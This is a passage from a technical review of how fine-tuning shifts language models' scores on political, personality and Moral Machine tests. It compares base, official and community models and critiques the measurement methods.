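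Still, the three methods have different weaknesses and all put the base models slightly left of centre, so a mild left lean in the base models is more likely than not. It is unclear how much of the chat models' stronger lean comes from later training. Rozado points out that incoherent writing weakens the base models' scores on every method, so later training could appear to amplify a lean when it only made the writing clearer.

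### Base models against their official versions

Studies since then have compared individual base models with official versions trained from them. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, used policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 American voters. They told each model to pretend to be a US voter and to support or oppose each policy, and placed its answers on a left–right scale calculated from the voters' answers. On this scale, strong Democrats averaged about −3 in 2022 and strong Republicans about +4. They ran each model five times with "Support" listed first and five times with "Oppose" first. The table shows how far left of its base model each official version scored.

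| Base model | Shift to the left, 2022 questions | Shift to the left, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |

All three official versions scored close to the average strong Democrat. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the lean comes mainly from later training, not pretraining. Their result for Llama fits that conclusion less well. On the 2022 questions, its base model already scored −1.73, between the average weak Democrat and the average strong one, which is more than half of the official version's score of about −2.7.

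A fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, had to be dropped because it chose whichever option came first, "Support" or "Oppose", on every question. Averaged over both orders, its answers would have looked perfectly balanced, so a centrist score can result from a habit of picking the first option.

The other three base models gave the same answer in both orders for more than 85% of the questions. That rules out pure noise and a strong preference for the first option, but not a habit of agreeing, because a model that supported everything would give the same answer every time. The survey includes questions on both banning assault rifles and making it easier to carry a concealed gun, so supporting everything would also give a mixture of left-wing and right-wing answers.

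Aldahoul and colleagues add that later training seems to make the models' politics more coherent as well as more left-wing. They score each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, and treat a low variance as a sign of consistency. But if p is the share of conservative answers, then

variance = 1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p)

so the variance depends only on how lopsided the answers are. An even mix gives 1, and the strong partisans' average of 0.61 corresponds to about one answer in five that goes against their side. A model that moves from an even mix to mostly liberal answers must show a lower variance. The gain in coherence is therefore largely the shift to the left measured a second time, and a model answering by coin toss would look just as "inconsistent" as the base models did.

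Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, directly addressed the habit of agreeing. They took 89 statements from the PCT and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey of attitudes, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one twice, once with the same meaning and once with the opposite political meaning. The original and its two rewrites, each asked in ten ways, gave 30 versions of every item. The models included Llama 2 at 7B and 13B and Mistral 7B, each in a base and an official version. Most prompts allowed a free reply, and a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples marked each reply as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral.

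For left-wing statements, and separately for right-wing ones, they calculated

bias = share of replies that agree − share that disagree

and combined the two as

total = (bias for right-wing statements − bias for left-wing statements) / 2

The total score ranges from −1 (fully left-wing) to +1 (fully right-wing). A model that agreed with 80% of the left-wing statements and 80% of the right-wing ones, and disagreed with 10% of each, would have a bias of 0.7 for both kinds and a total of zero. A tendency to agree cancels out in the same way on a balanced personality scale.

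With this control, the official models still scored to the left of their base models in the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families, which strengthens the case that their lean is more than a habit of agreeing. The base models again averaged about zero, but the average was misleading for at least one of them. Llama 2 7B scored moderately left-wing when the prompt began "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right-wing when it began "Please respond to the provided statement", so it had no single position for later training to reveal or replace. Llama-2-chat 7B scored left-wing with the second opening too. Faulborn and colleagues also found that the PCT exaggerated the cultural lean of both Mistral models compared with the survey statements, so the choice of test can also change the size of a gap.

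A third study, *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), found a smaller effect of later training. It tested base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The base models did not answer yes or no when asked directly, but they did when the prompt included examples. Instruction tuning then had only a small or moderate effect on most of the seven target questions. It reversed the direction of the bias on several, including a question about stay-at-home parenting for Llama 3.1 at both 8B and 70B. These results agree with the modest shift that Aldahoul and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 70B. They also suggest that part of the large gap in other studies comes from base models failing to answer, and that a single left–right score can hide changes in opposite directions.

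### What the data show about community fine-tunes

None of these three studies pairs a community fine-tune with an official model from the same base. The most useful published comparison is in Rozado's 2025 study. He converted the scores from each of his four methods to z-scores and averaged them. He then ranked the 20 chat models from least to most politically biased, and all of them leaned left. Two pairs of these models share a base. One pair includes Zephyr, the Hugging Face fine-tune described earlier, and the other includes Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral, an earlier community model in the Hermes line.

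| Base | Model | Released by | Rank out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral-Instruct v0.2 | Original developer | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B beta | Community | 5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mixtral Instruct v0.1 | Original developer | 7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral DPO | Community | 18 |

In both pairs the community model leans further left, but if either direction were equally likely, this would happen by chance a quarter of the time. The two Mistral 7B models rank close together, with Llama-2-chat 7B, which has a different base, between them at rank 4. The Mixtral models are 11 places apart, though a gap of several places may reflect a tiny difference in score. Meta's three sizes of Llama-2-chat had broadly the same training and still ranked 4th, 9th and 11th. The Mixtral gap is larger than that spread and may well reflect the different fine-tuning. Nous Hermes is next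 to GPT-4o, at rank 17, which is consistent with the shared-teacher explanation but is only weak evidence for it.

Aldahoul and colleagues publish issue-by-issue scores for about 40 newer models, on a scale where the average strong Democrat is 0 and the average strong Republican is 1. Almost all the models are official releases. One exception is Calme 3.3 3B, a community fine-tune that scored −0.34 on abortion but 1.22 on policing, beyond the average strong Republican. The list includes no official version of the same base, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning caused the unusual policing score.

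Two official models, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, appear to share a base, so comparing them is the closest these data come to comparing fine-tunes of a single base. They have identical scores on five of the eight issues in the 2022 survey. On immigration, however, Llama 3.1 scored 0.94 and Llama 3.3 scored 0.00, a difference nearly as large as that between the two parties' strongest supporters.

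That gap probably reflects a difference of two answers. The immigration score uses four questions, and most models scored 0, 0.50 or 0.94, as if each changed answer moved the score by about half a point. Aldahoul and colleagues also reworded the instruction, for example by replacing "pretend" with "imagine". For Llama 3.1 70B, kappa between the original and reworded answers was about 0.59. If chance agreement is around half, roughly one answer in five changed. On a four-question scale, that is nearly one answer per rewording, so changing one verb in the prompt could remove about half of the gap.

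## Whether the content of the training data explains the change in scores

Released fine-tunes differ in more than their training data, so some researchers have trained their own copies of a single model, varying only the training data. Some of these experiments used data unrelated to politics or personality, and others used data written to produce a particular character.

### Political scores after training on neutral text

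In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) started from four official instruct models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3, Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They trained each model on four tasks, with one neutral and one political dataset per task.

| Task | Neutral data | Political data |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews, labelled positive or negative | News articles, labelled left, right or centre |
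| Conversation | FineTome, a general instruction dataset | US voters' conversations with language models about politics |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political question-and-answer sessions |
| Summarisation | Scientific papers | News stories about politics |

Counting the original, each model had nine versions. Kamal and colleagues ran the PCT on each version under ten prompts and eight combinations of generation settings, such as temperature. Of these 2,880 tests, they discarded those in which a fine-tune did not answer all the statements, which left 2,693.

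To separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompt, they used a two-way analysis of variance. It treats each PCT score as a sum:

score = overall average + prompt effect + fine-tuning effect + interaction + error

The interaction is the part of the fine-tuning effect that depends on the prompt. For each of the three effects, the test calculates

F = (variation due to the effect, per degree of freedom) / (unexplained variation, per degree of freedom)

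An F near 1 means the effect explains no more of the variation in scores than chance would. When the scores violated the test's assumptions, Kamal and colleagues used a rank-based version.

| Model and score | F for prompt | F for fine-tuning | F for interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, social | 3.9 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Mistral, economic | 11.2 | 221 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3, social | 4.5 | 27.3 | 1.0 (not significant) |
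| Llama 3, economic | 4.9 | 44.0 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Fine-tuning changed both scores in both models. The size of the change depended on the prompt in Mistral, but there was no clear sign of this in Llama 3.

Fine-tuning looks far more important than wording in the table partly because F divides each factor's variation by its degrees of freedom. The ten prompts have nine degrees of freedom, while the choice between "fine-tuned" and "not fine-tuned" has one. Multiplying F by the degrees of freedom roughly indicates the total variation each factor accounts for. For Llama 3's economic score, this is about 44 for both factors. For Mistral's, it is about 221 for fine-tuning and 101 for the prompt.

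Kamal and colleagues then compared each fine-tune with the model it started from. Neutral data produced a significant shift in 26 of 32 comparisons (four models, four tasks and two scores) and political data in 24, which suggests that political content did not drive the changes. Training Llama 3 on mathematics problems moved its economic score by 3.2 points, more than any of the four political datasets did.

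They conclude that the political content of the data doesn't affect how far scores shift, and they doubt that the PCT measures political leaning in a model at all. They argue that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, so a valid test shouldn't register such a change in a model. The analogy is loose, since fine-tuning alters the weights a model uses for every answer and reading a formula does nothing comparable to a person. Still, if an economic score can move three points after training on mathematics, a three-point gap between two released models is weak evidence that their opinions differ.

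### Direction and size

A count of significant shifts doesn't show their direction or size. Two datasets that pushed a score in opposite directions would each add one to the count. The threshold is also unclear, because Kamal and colleagues mention a 1% significance level but count some shifts that are significant only at 5%.

The table below shows the average absolute differences in their detailed results across the 15 pairs of fine-tunes with published figures (Mistral's question-answering pair is missing).

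| Comparison | Social score | Economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model and neutral fine-tune | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Starting model and political fine-tune | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Neutral and political fine-tune, same task | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The first two rows support Kamal and colleagues, since neutral data moved the scores about as far as political data did. The third row complicates their conclusion, because on average the two fine-tunes ended up further from each other than from the model they both started from. Their social scores differed significantly at the 1% level in 12 of the 15 pairs. For example, FineTome moved Llama 3's social score 0.8 points one way, and the political conversations moved it 1.5 points the other way.

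The choice of dataset seems to matter, but knowing that a dataset is political doesn't help predict the result. This isn't very surprising, because the news articles came from the left, the right and the centre, so there was no reason to expect them to push a model towards one side.

It is harder to say whether these differences come from the content of the datasets or from randomness in training. Two training runs on the same data can give different models, because the random seed affects things like the order of the examples. Kamal and colleagues used three seeds only for the scientific papers, and they compared the resulting models on summary quality, not PCT scores. Part of the gap between a neutral and a political fine-tune could therefore be random variation between runs.

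One of their checks suggests that such accidents can be large. They trained a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the film reviews twice, once with its weights at full precision and once with them compressed to four bits each. The social score moved 4.1 points in one direction at full precision and 3.8 points in the other direction at four bits. The reviews were the same both times, so their content cannot explain the difference.

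The statistical significance is also overstated. Generation settings had little effect on most of the scores, so the 80 tests of each version are closer to ten tests repeated eight times. The analysis of variance also pools hundreds of results from only eight fine-tunes per model and treats these repeated runs as independent evidence.

FineTome is the dataset most like those used to train OpenHermes and similar models. Fine-tuning on it moved Mistral's economic score by 3.9 points and Llama 3's by 2.2 points in the same direction, moved Gemma's by 0.7 points in the opposite direction, and had no clear effect on Falcon's. The content could still explain these results if FineTome drew all four models towards one position from different sides. Kamal and colleagues report the changes as numbers but show the positions themselves only in charts, and only for some of the models.

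All four models had also been post-trained by their developers before the experiment. Training such a model to label film reviews could weaken its existing habits, such as hedging or avoiding the extreme options, without adding any political content. Most of the community fine-tunes in this report started from a base model, which had no such habits.

### Two instruction datasets and one base model

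Bhatia and colleagues started from the base versions of Llama 3 at 3B and 8B and Qwen 3 at 4B and 8B. They trained each model on WildChat or Alpaca and tested it at regular intervals during training.

Bhatia and colleagues test models with 550 questions on 11 topics, drawn from a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. One question asks, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The model writes five answers to each question. GPT-4o assigns each answer probabilities of support, opposition and neutrality, and the researchers average these over the 250 answers on each topic. Answering yes to the immigration question counts as opposing immigration, so a model that agrees with every question does not automatically score as supportive. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o to 93% of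 25,000 answers.

They describe each change with two numbers:

drift magnitude = average probability of a stance after training − the same probability before

drift time = training steps until the stance comes close to its highest or lowest level / all training steps

Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. The model had made nearly all of this change after 9% of the training (a drift time of 0.09). Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive one by 0.15.

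Bhatia and colleagues also searched the two datasets for examples that resembled their test questions, and labelled them the same way. In WildChat, 72% of these examples were neutral, and in Alpaca, 67% were supportive. Each dataset therefore moved the model towards the stance of its own answers. This is better evidence for an effect of content than the PCT results, because the direction of the change matches a measured property of the data. The evidence also comes from free-text answers, so a preference for option A cannot have produced it.

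The two datasets also differ in size, though. WildChat supplied about 256,000 training examples and Alpaca about 47,000, which may be one reason WildChat had the larger effect. In a sample of 500 "neutral" WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions, so much of what the model learned from WildChat may have been GPT-3.5's tendency to decline to answer rather than moderate views on immigration.

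Bhatia and colleagues next applied three kinds of preference optimisation, PPO, DPO and SimPO, to the fine-tuned models. PPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers commonly use for RLHF. SimPO resembles DPO but does not use a frozen copy of the model, and it trains toward a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected answers.

Most of the changes from training on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, were small. Support for abortion, for instance, rose by between 0.05 and 0.11, depending on the method. But SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, well above the 0.15 increase in support for immigration from Alpaca. Bhatia and colleagues call the overall effect minimal, which is too strong for some topics.

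To test the effect of preference optimisation when the answers clearly disagree, the researchers had Qwen2.5 72B write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supportive answers as chosen in one condition and the opposing answers as chosen in the other. The table shows how much the probability of the chosen stance changed in the Llama 3 3B model that had first been trained on WildChat.

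| Method | Immigration, support chosen | Immigration, opposition chosen | Abortion, support chosen | Abortion, opposition chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

DPO training made a model that had mostly stayed neutral on abortion almost uniformly supportive or almost uniformly opposed, depending only on which answers were labeled "chosen". The same prompts and answers had almost no effect with PPO, so how much the content of the training data matters here depends on the training method.

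Bhatia and colleagues attribute the difference to the methods' formulas. PPO penalises movement away from the earlier model, and SimPO makes little further correction once the margin is wide enough. They support their explanation for PPO by showing that a weaker penalty allows larger changes. But they also trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times higher than for PPO and SimPO. The learning rate affects how far each step moves the weights, so it could account for part of the difference. They took these settings from common practice, and people who build community models may well use similar ones.

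### Data chosen to instil a character

If the slant of the answers in the training data explains the change in scores, data with a deliberate and consistent slant should have a clear effect. Rozado tested this on GPT-3.5 with two training sets of about 7 million tokens each, less than 2% of the amount used for Hermes 3.

Rozado trained LeftWingGPT on 34,434 passages, including articles from magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker* and extracts from books by writers such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz. RightWingGPT was trained on 31,848 passages, including articles from *National Review* and *The American Conservative* and extracts from writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell. Rozado also used GPT-3.5 to write left-leaning and right-leaning answers to political questions, and added them to the matching set. A third model, DepolarizingGPT, was trained on material meant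 to combine the two sides.

On political tests, LeftWingGPT moved left, RightWingGPT moved right, and DepolarizingGPT scored closer to the centre. Because all three began as the same model, a general disturbance from further training can't explain why two of them moved in opposite directions. But the experiment doesn't show how much the magazines and books contributed. The generated answers look much more like answers to a political test than the magazines and books do, and they may have caused most of the change in scores.

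Personality has been harder to instil than politics. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, wanted training data based on how people with different traits actually write. They started with 846,304 Facebook posts whose authors had Big Five scores, and trained five "expert" versions of Llama 3 8B on them, one per trait. They then used the experts to steer an ordinary chat model as it wrote replies in everyday conversations. At each step, both models give every possible next token a score, and the method adds the two:

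combined score = chat model's score + γ × expert's score

A larger γ gives the expert more influence. The method produced 100,000 short dialogues, 20,000 per trait, with half of the replies written to be high in the trait and half low.

Li and colleagues trained the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 Instruct on these dialogues, using either SFT or DPO, and then gave them the BFI. The table shows average scores across the five traits, first for models meant to score high and then for models meant to score low.

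| Model | Instruction only | SFT and instruction | DPO and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.7 / 2.0 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 4.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 5.0 / 1.4 |

Most of the large differences between high and low scores don't come from the training. The trained models' test prompts still specified which trait to show and at what level, as in training. Models given only an instruction, without the training, scored nearly as well. The largest benefit of training in the table is 0.4 points, and on a second questionnaire DPO made the 8B model slightly worse at scoring low. The results show that the dialogues can help a model follow a personality instruction, but not that the trained model would have the trait without one. Testers would normally run a released fine-tune without such an instruction.

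Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, had less success with a smaller set of human writing. They used 2,467 personal essays, averaging about 770 words, each labeled high or low on every Big Five trait. They trained five models, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-3.5, and tested them on all 32 combinations of high and low. The prompts named the combination the model was supposed to show.

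No model matched more than three of the 32 profiles on all five traits. A model that gave the same profile regardless of the prompt would match one. Gemma 7B matched three before training on the essays, two after SFT and one after preference optimisation. Rajput and colleagues repeated the experiment with "uncensored" versions of three of the models and got much the same results.

Matching all five traits is a strict standard. A model that got each trait right 62% of the time, independently of the others, would match only about three profiles out of 32. Rajput and colleagues consider the standard fair because a personality consists of all five traits, and they criticise earlier work for counting success one trait at a time. They suggest that free-form essays contain too few clues to the writer's personality. For example, an extravert's only essay may be about homework.

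Training on the essays had one consistent effect, which was to reduce the variance of the questionnaire answers by roughly 15% to 33%. Rajput and colleagues interpret this as a gain in reliability. But they calculated the variance across the 32 target profiles, and a model that follows its instructions should answer differently for different profiles. Some of the reduction could therefore mean that the models had become worse at telling the profiles apart.

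### The Machine Mindset models and their retest

*Machine Mindset* aimed to train personality into the weights, so that the model would show it without being told to. It describes 16 models in English and 16 in Chinese, one for each MBTI type. The developers used ChatGPT to match each Alpaca instruction to the most suitable of the four MBTI contrasts and write two answers, one for each side. To make an INFP model, they trained it on the introverted, intuitive, feeling and perceiving answers, then on questions and answers about its own personality. They then used DPO to make it favour its side of each contrast over the opposite one.

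This is close to a controlled experiment, since the instructions stay the same and only the character of the answers changes. The paper reports that the models' questionnaire results matched their intended types. However, this is a weak test because the second training stage trains the models to describe themselves, and a model trained to describe itself as an introvert should be able to do so again on a questionnaire.

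Zhang and colleagues independently tested the models with the same MBTI procedure they used for their pairs of base and tuned models. They identify the English models as fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B and the Chinese ones as fine-tunes of Baichuan 7B, another chat model. Their published scores for three of the models are much less tidy.

| Intended type | Extraversion | Sensing | Thinking | Judging | Type by these scores |
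|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFJ | 63% | 55% | 24% | 75% | ESFJ |
| ESFJ | 79% | 44% | 24% | 71% | ENFJ |
| ISTP | 50% | 47% | 53% | 42% | ENTP |

All three models scored on the intended side for thinking or feeling and for judging or perceiving. Neither model intended to be introverted scored as introverted, although the ISTP model missed by a fraction of a percentage point. Both scored lower on extraversion than the one intended to be extraverted, so the training may have moved them in the intended direction without overcoming the extraversion that most chat models show by default on this test.

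Extraversion and introversion received fewer of the Alpaca instructions than any other contrast, but a shortage of data doesn't seem to explain this result. Sensing and intuition received the most, and all three models still scored on the wrong side. The model trained to be intuitive scored higher on sensing than the two trained to be sensing. Most of these scores are close to 50%, so they may be little more than noise, but they give no sign that more examples produced a stronger trait.

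### What follows for ordinary instruction data

How consistently the training answers lean one way is a better guide to what a model learns than what the developer intends. Training on Alpaca and WildChat changed models' stances, although no one intended it to. Two thirds of Alpaca's answers on the tested topics were supportive. Researchers who trained models on essays and MBTI answers were trying to change the models' personality and often failed. An introvert's essay about college life, for example, doesn't lean one way as regularly as Alpaca's answers do.

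Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's answers to real users, as the WildChat models did, so it may well have picked up a similar tendency to stay neutral or decline. Dolphin should show less of this tendency, because Hartford filtered the data to make the model more compliant. DPO's effect on NeuralChat's opinions depends on whether the chosen answers took different stances from the rejected ones or were only better written. Researchers could check these guesses by labelling a sample of the training answers, as Bhatia and colleagues did, before looking at the models' scores.

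When the labels and the scores agree in direction, content is a plausible cause of a gap between two sibling models, but the gap also has to be large enough. In the experiments by Kamal and colleagues, training on almost anything moved PCT scores by about a point on average, and sometimes by three or four. A gap of one or two points between an official model and a community one could therefore have occurred whatever the data contained. To rule out a general effect of retraining, a researcher would have to train the same base model several times on each dataset, with different seeds, and show that scores differ more between datasets than between runs on the same dataset.

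## Moral dilemmas and moral foundations across models with one base

The developers of Llama-2-chat and Vicuna probably didn't train their models to decide whom a runaway car should kill, so any difference in the two models' preferences in such dilemmas is a by-product of training meant for something else. Dilemmas are therefore a useful check on the four explanations, provided the models' answers depend on the dilemma's content.

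### The Moral Machine and its scores

The Moral Machine began as a website that asked people what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Awad and colleagues collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and published the results in 2018. Each scenario has two possible outcomes, and in each the car kills one group and spares the other. The groups can differ in species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. Scenarios also vary in whether the car stays on course or swerves, whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

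Takemoto (2023) turned the scenarios into text in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*. In one example, the car in Case 1 continues ahead and kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing on a red signal. In Case 2, it swerves into a concrete barrier and kills the man, woman and boy inside. Takemoto asked the model which case is better for autonomous driving and told it to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". He generated 50,000 such scenarios.

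Most scenarios vary several attributes at once, so a single answer reveals little about any one of them. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) extracts the effect of each attribute from many answers. The files described in *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023) give each scenario two rows, one per group, and mark each group 1 if the model saved it and 0 if not. For age,

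AMCE = share of younger groups saved − share of older groups saved

The invented example below has four scenarios and two models.

| Scenario | Case 1 spares | Case 2 spares | Model X picks | X spares | Model Y picks | Y spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Young | Old | Case 1 | Young | Case 1 | Young |
| 2 | Old | Young | Case 2 | Young | Case 1 | Old |
| 3 | Young | Old | Case 2 | Old | Case 1 | Young |
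| 4 | Old | Young | Case 2 | Young | Case 1 | Old |

Model X saves three of the four younger groups and one of the four older ones, so its AMCE for age is 3/4 − 1/4 = +0.5. Model Y picks Case 1 every time, so it saves two of each and scores 0. In a full study, a regression estimates all nine effects together. Because the scenario generator sets the attributes at random, the influence of the other eight attributes should average out.

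Researchers then summarise how far a model is from people with

distance = √[ (human AMCE₁ − model AMCE₁)² + … + (human AMCE₉ − model AMCE₉)² ]

A distance of 0 would mean that the model weighs all nine attributes exactly as the average participant did.

### Llama-2-chat and Vicuna

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) is the largest comparison that includes models sharing a base. Its 52 models include Llama-2-chat 7B and Vicuna 7B and 13B. The table combines its results with Takemoto's earlier ones for Llama-2-chat. The age and fitness results for Llama-2-chat come from a replication, *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025).

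| Attribute | People | Llama-2-chat 7B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women, slightly (0.1) | Men (below −0.1) | About 0 | Men (−0.2) |
| Species | Humans (0.6) | Near neutral | About 0 | Pets (−0.2) |
| Age | Young | Old | About 0 | Old |
| Number | Larger group (about 0.7) | Larger group | Smaller group, slightly | Smaller group, slightly |
| Legality | Law-abiding (0.4) | Lawbreakers, slightly | Neutral | Neutral |
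| Fitness | Fit (0.2) | Fit | Less fit | Not the less fit |

The two 7B models with the same base differ most clearly in how they respond to group size. Llama-2-chat tends to save the larger group, which was one of its strongest preferences in Takemoto's study, while Vicuna slightly favours saving the smaller one.

Vicuna's results don't fit the shared-teacher explanation well. Vicuna learned from answers written by ChatGPT, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, most strongly preferred saving more people over fewer, humans over pets, and women over men. Vicuna 7B shows none of these preferences. Either such preferences don't pass from teacher to student through ordinary conversations, or Vicuna's answers to these questions have little to do with its preferences.

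### Impartiality or a habit

An AMCE near zero could mean that a model deliberately ignores gender and age, as many codes of ethics would require. It could also come from random answers or from picking the same case every time, as Model Y does, which is similar to the bias towards option "A".

Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's scenarios were not balanced between the two cases. By their count, Case 1 went with saving the larger group in 6,256 scenarios and the smaller in 2,086. The other five character attributes were just as lopsided, with Case 1 favouring pets, older people, high status, fitness and men. If a model picks Case 1 with probability q whatever the scenario says, then on each of these attributes

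size of AMCE ≈ 0.5 × (2q − 1)

A model that always picked Case 1 would therefore score about +0.5 for number and −0.5 for species, gender and age, and would appear to have strong and unusual moral views.

The later study probably used the same generator, since it follows Takemoto's method. If so, Vicuna 7B's zeros are consistent with picking each case about equally often, with little regard to who is in it, but not with always picking the same case, which would have produced large scores.

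A lean towards Case 1 may explain much of Vicuna 13B's profile, but not all of it. Picking Case 1 in 70% of scenarios would produce its −0.2 for both gender and species, and would also favour older people, as its answers do. But it should also favour larger groups, and Vicuna 13B slightly favours smaller ones.

Oh and Demberg found that 53% of Llama-2-chat 7B's valid answers were Case 1 and 47% were Case 2. If that lean were the same in every scenario, it would create an AMCE of only 0.03, too little to explain a preference for men stronger than 0.1. But strong leans in opposite directions for different kinds of scenario can also average out to a split near half.

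Their other experiments suggest that the model's choices more likely reflect a response habit than a moral preference. When they replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", Llama-2-chat nearly always picked (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed. They then built balanced scenarios and asked about each in 16 formats. Swapping the order of the two outcomes changed which one the model chose in 51.7% of cases, about the rate expected from random choice. None of its answers stayed the same across all 16 formats.

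The balanced scenarios also show that a tendency to pick the same option can make models from one base look alike. Oh and Demberg tested two versions of OLMo trained from the same base, one with SFT and the other with both SFT and DPO. Both had AMCEs near zero for many attributes, but the SFT version picked Case 2 in 99% of scenarios and the DPO version in 96%. From the AMCEs alone, a tester might have reported that both models treat young and old alike.

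A tester can tell these possibilities apart by presenting every scenario twice, with the outcomes in opposite orders, and recording both the case and the group the model chooses.

| Behaviour | Share of Case 1 picks | Same group saved in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same case | Near 0% or 100% | Almost never |
| Answers at random | About 50% | About half the time |
| Ignores gender but follows other attributes | About 50% | Usually, if the groups also differ in number or species |

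The condition in the last row is needed because an impartial model's choices will look random when two groups differ only in gender. To distinguish impartiality from random answering, the tester has to check that the same model answers consistently when the choice is between one person and five, or between a person and a cat.

None of these studies ran that check on Vicuna, but its published scores make principled impartiality unlikely. A recognisable moral position could explain treating men and women alike, but not a lack of preference between humans and pets combined with a slight preference for the death of more people. Most likely, the majority of Vicuna 7B's answers don't depend on the content of the dilemma.

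An AMCE is calculated only from scenarios in which a model made a clear choice, so it leaves out refusals to choose, the replies that come closest to impartiality. Llama-2-chat 7B gave no clear choice in about 20% of Takemoto's scenarios, and the 13B version in nearly all of them, so Takemoto left the 13B model out. Some of the replies Oh and Demberg discarded said that the model could not choose because people would die either way. The AMCEs of two models with the same base may therefore cover different scenarios.

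### Gaps between siblings, sizes and releases

*Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2025) measured the distance from human judgments for 32 open models. It did not test Llama 2, but its results for Vicuna v1.5 and later Llama models are more precise than bin Ahmad and Takemoto's, which are rounded. The distances for Llama-2-chat and the 70B models below come from bin Ahmad and Takemoto.

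| Comparison | Distances from people | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B and Vicuna 7B (siblings) | 1.1 and 1.18 | About 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B (apparently siblings) | 0.7 and 0.8 | About 0.1 |
| Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 13B (different sizes) | 1.180 and 1.196 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B (official releases) | 0.893 and 1.570 | 0.68 |

The gap between the two official 8B releases is several times the gap between Llama-2-chat and Vicuna. Both studies found the larger gap, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto put the distances at 0.8 and 1.6. Meta released a new base model with Llama 3.1, so the gap could come from pretraining, later training or both. A community fine-tune therefore has to be compared with the official release from its own base.

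The differences between models with the same base are too small to mean much. When both studies measured the same model, their results usually agreed to within about 0.1, but for Gemma 2 27B one study found 1.1 and the other 1.42.

Similar distances also don't imply similar preferences. The two Vicunas are almost equally far from people, yet the larger one favours men and pets and the smaller one favours neither. Part of the reason is that a distance of about 1.1 is easy to reach without any preferences. A model with an AMCE of 0 for everything would be as far from people as people's own scores are from zero. The rounded human values for number, species, legality, status, fitness, gender and passengers or pedestrians (0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1) give

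√(0.49 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 1.08

Adding the two missing attributes can only increase this figure. Llama-2-chat 7B and both Vicunas are therefore about as far from people as a model that chooses at random. Llama 3 8B is somewhat closer. Llama 3.1 8B is further away, which is only possible if some of its preferences or habits go against people's. For example, it tends to save fewer characters, with an AMCE of −0.3, though picking Case 2 about 80% of the time would produce the same score on Takemoto's unbalanced scenarios.

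An experiment by Kwon and colleagues points the same way. They used dropout, which randomly disables part of a model's attention mechanism, while the models answered. Most models moved closer to human judgments. With a tenth of the attention weights dropped, Qwen3 1.7B's distance from those judgments fell from 1.81 to 1.30, while the two Vicunas hardly moved. Kwon and colleagues conclude that making models less confident can improve their alignment with people. That may be right for Llama 3 70B, whose distance fell from 0.69 to 0.52, closer than random answers could get. But Qwen3 1.7B started so far from people that noise would bring it closer just by weakening its preferences, without making its judgments more human.

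Size explains some of the variation between models. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters, and found

distance ∝ size^(−0.10)

A tenfold increase in size thus reduces the distance by about 21%. Going from 7B to 13B should reduce it by about 6%, or from 1.18 to 1.11 for Vicuna, but Vicuna's distance rose slightly. This is not very surprising, because the formula accounts for only half of the variation and small models scatter widely around it.

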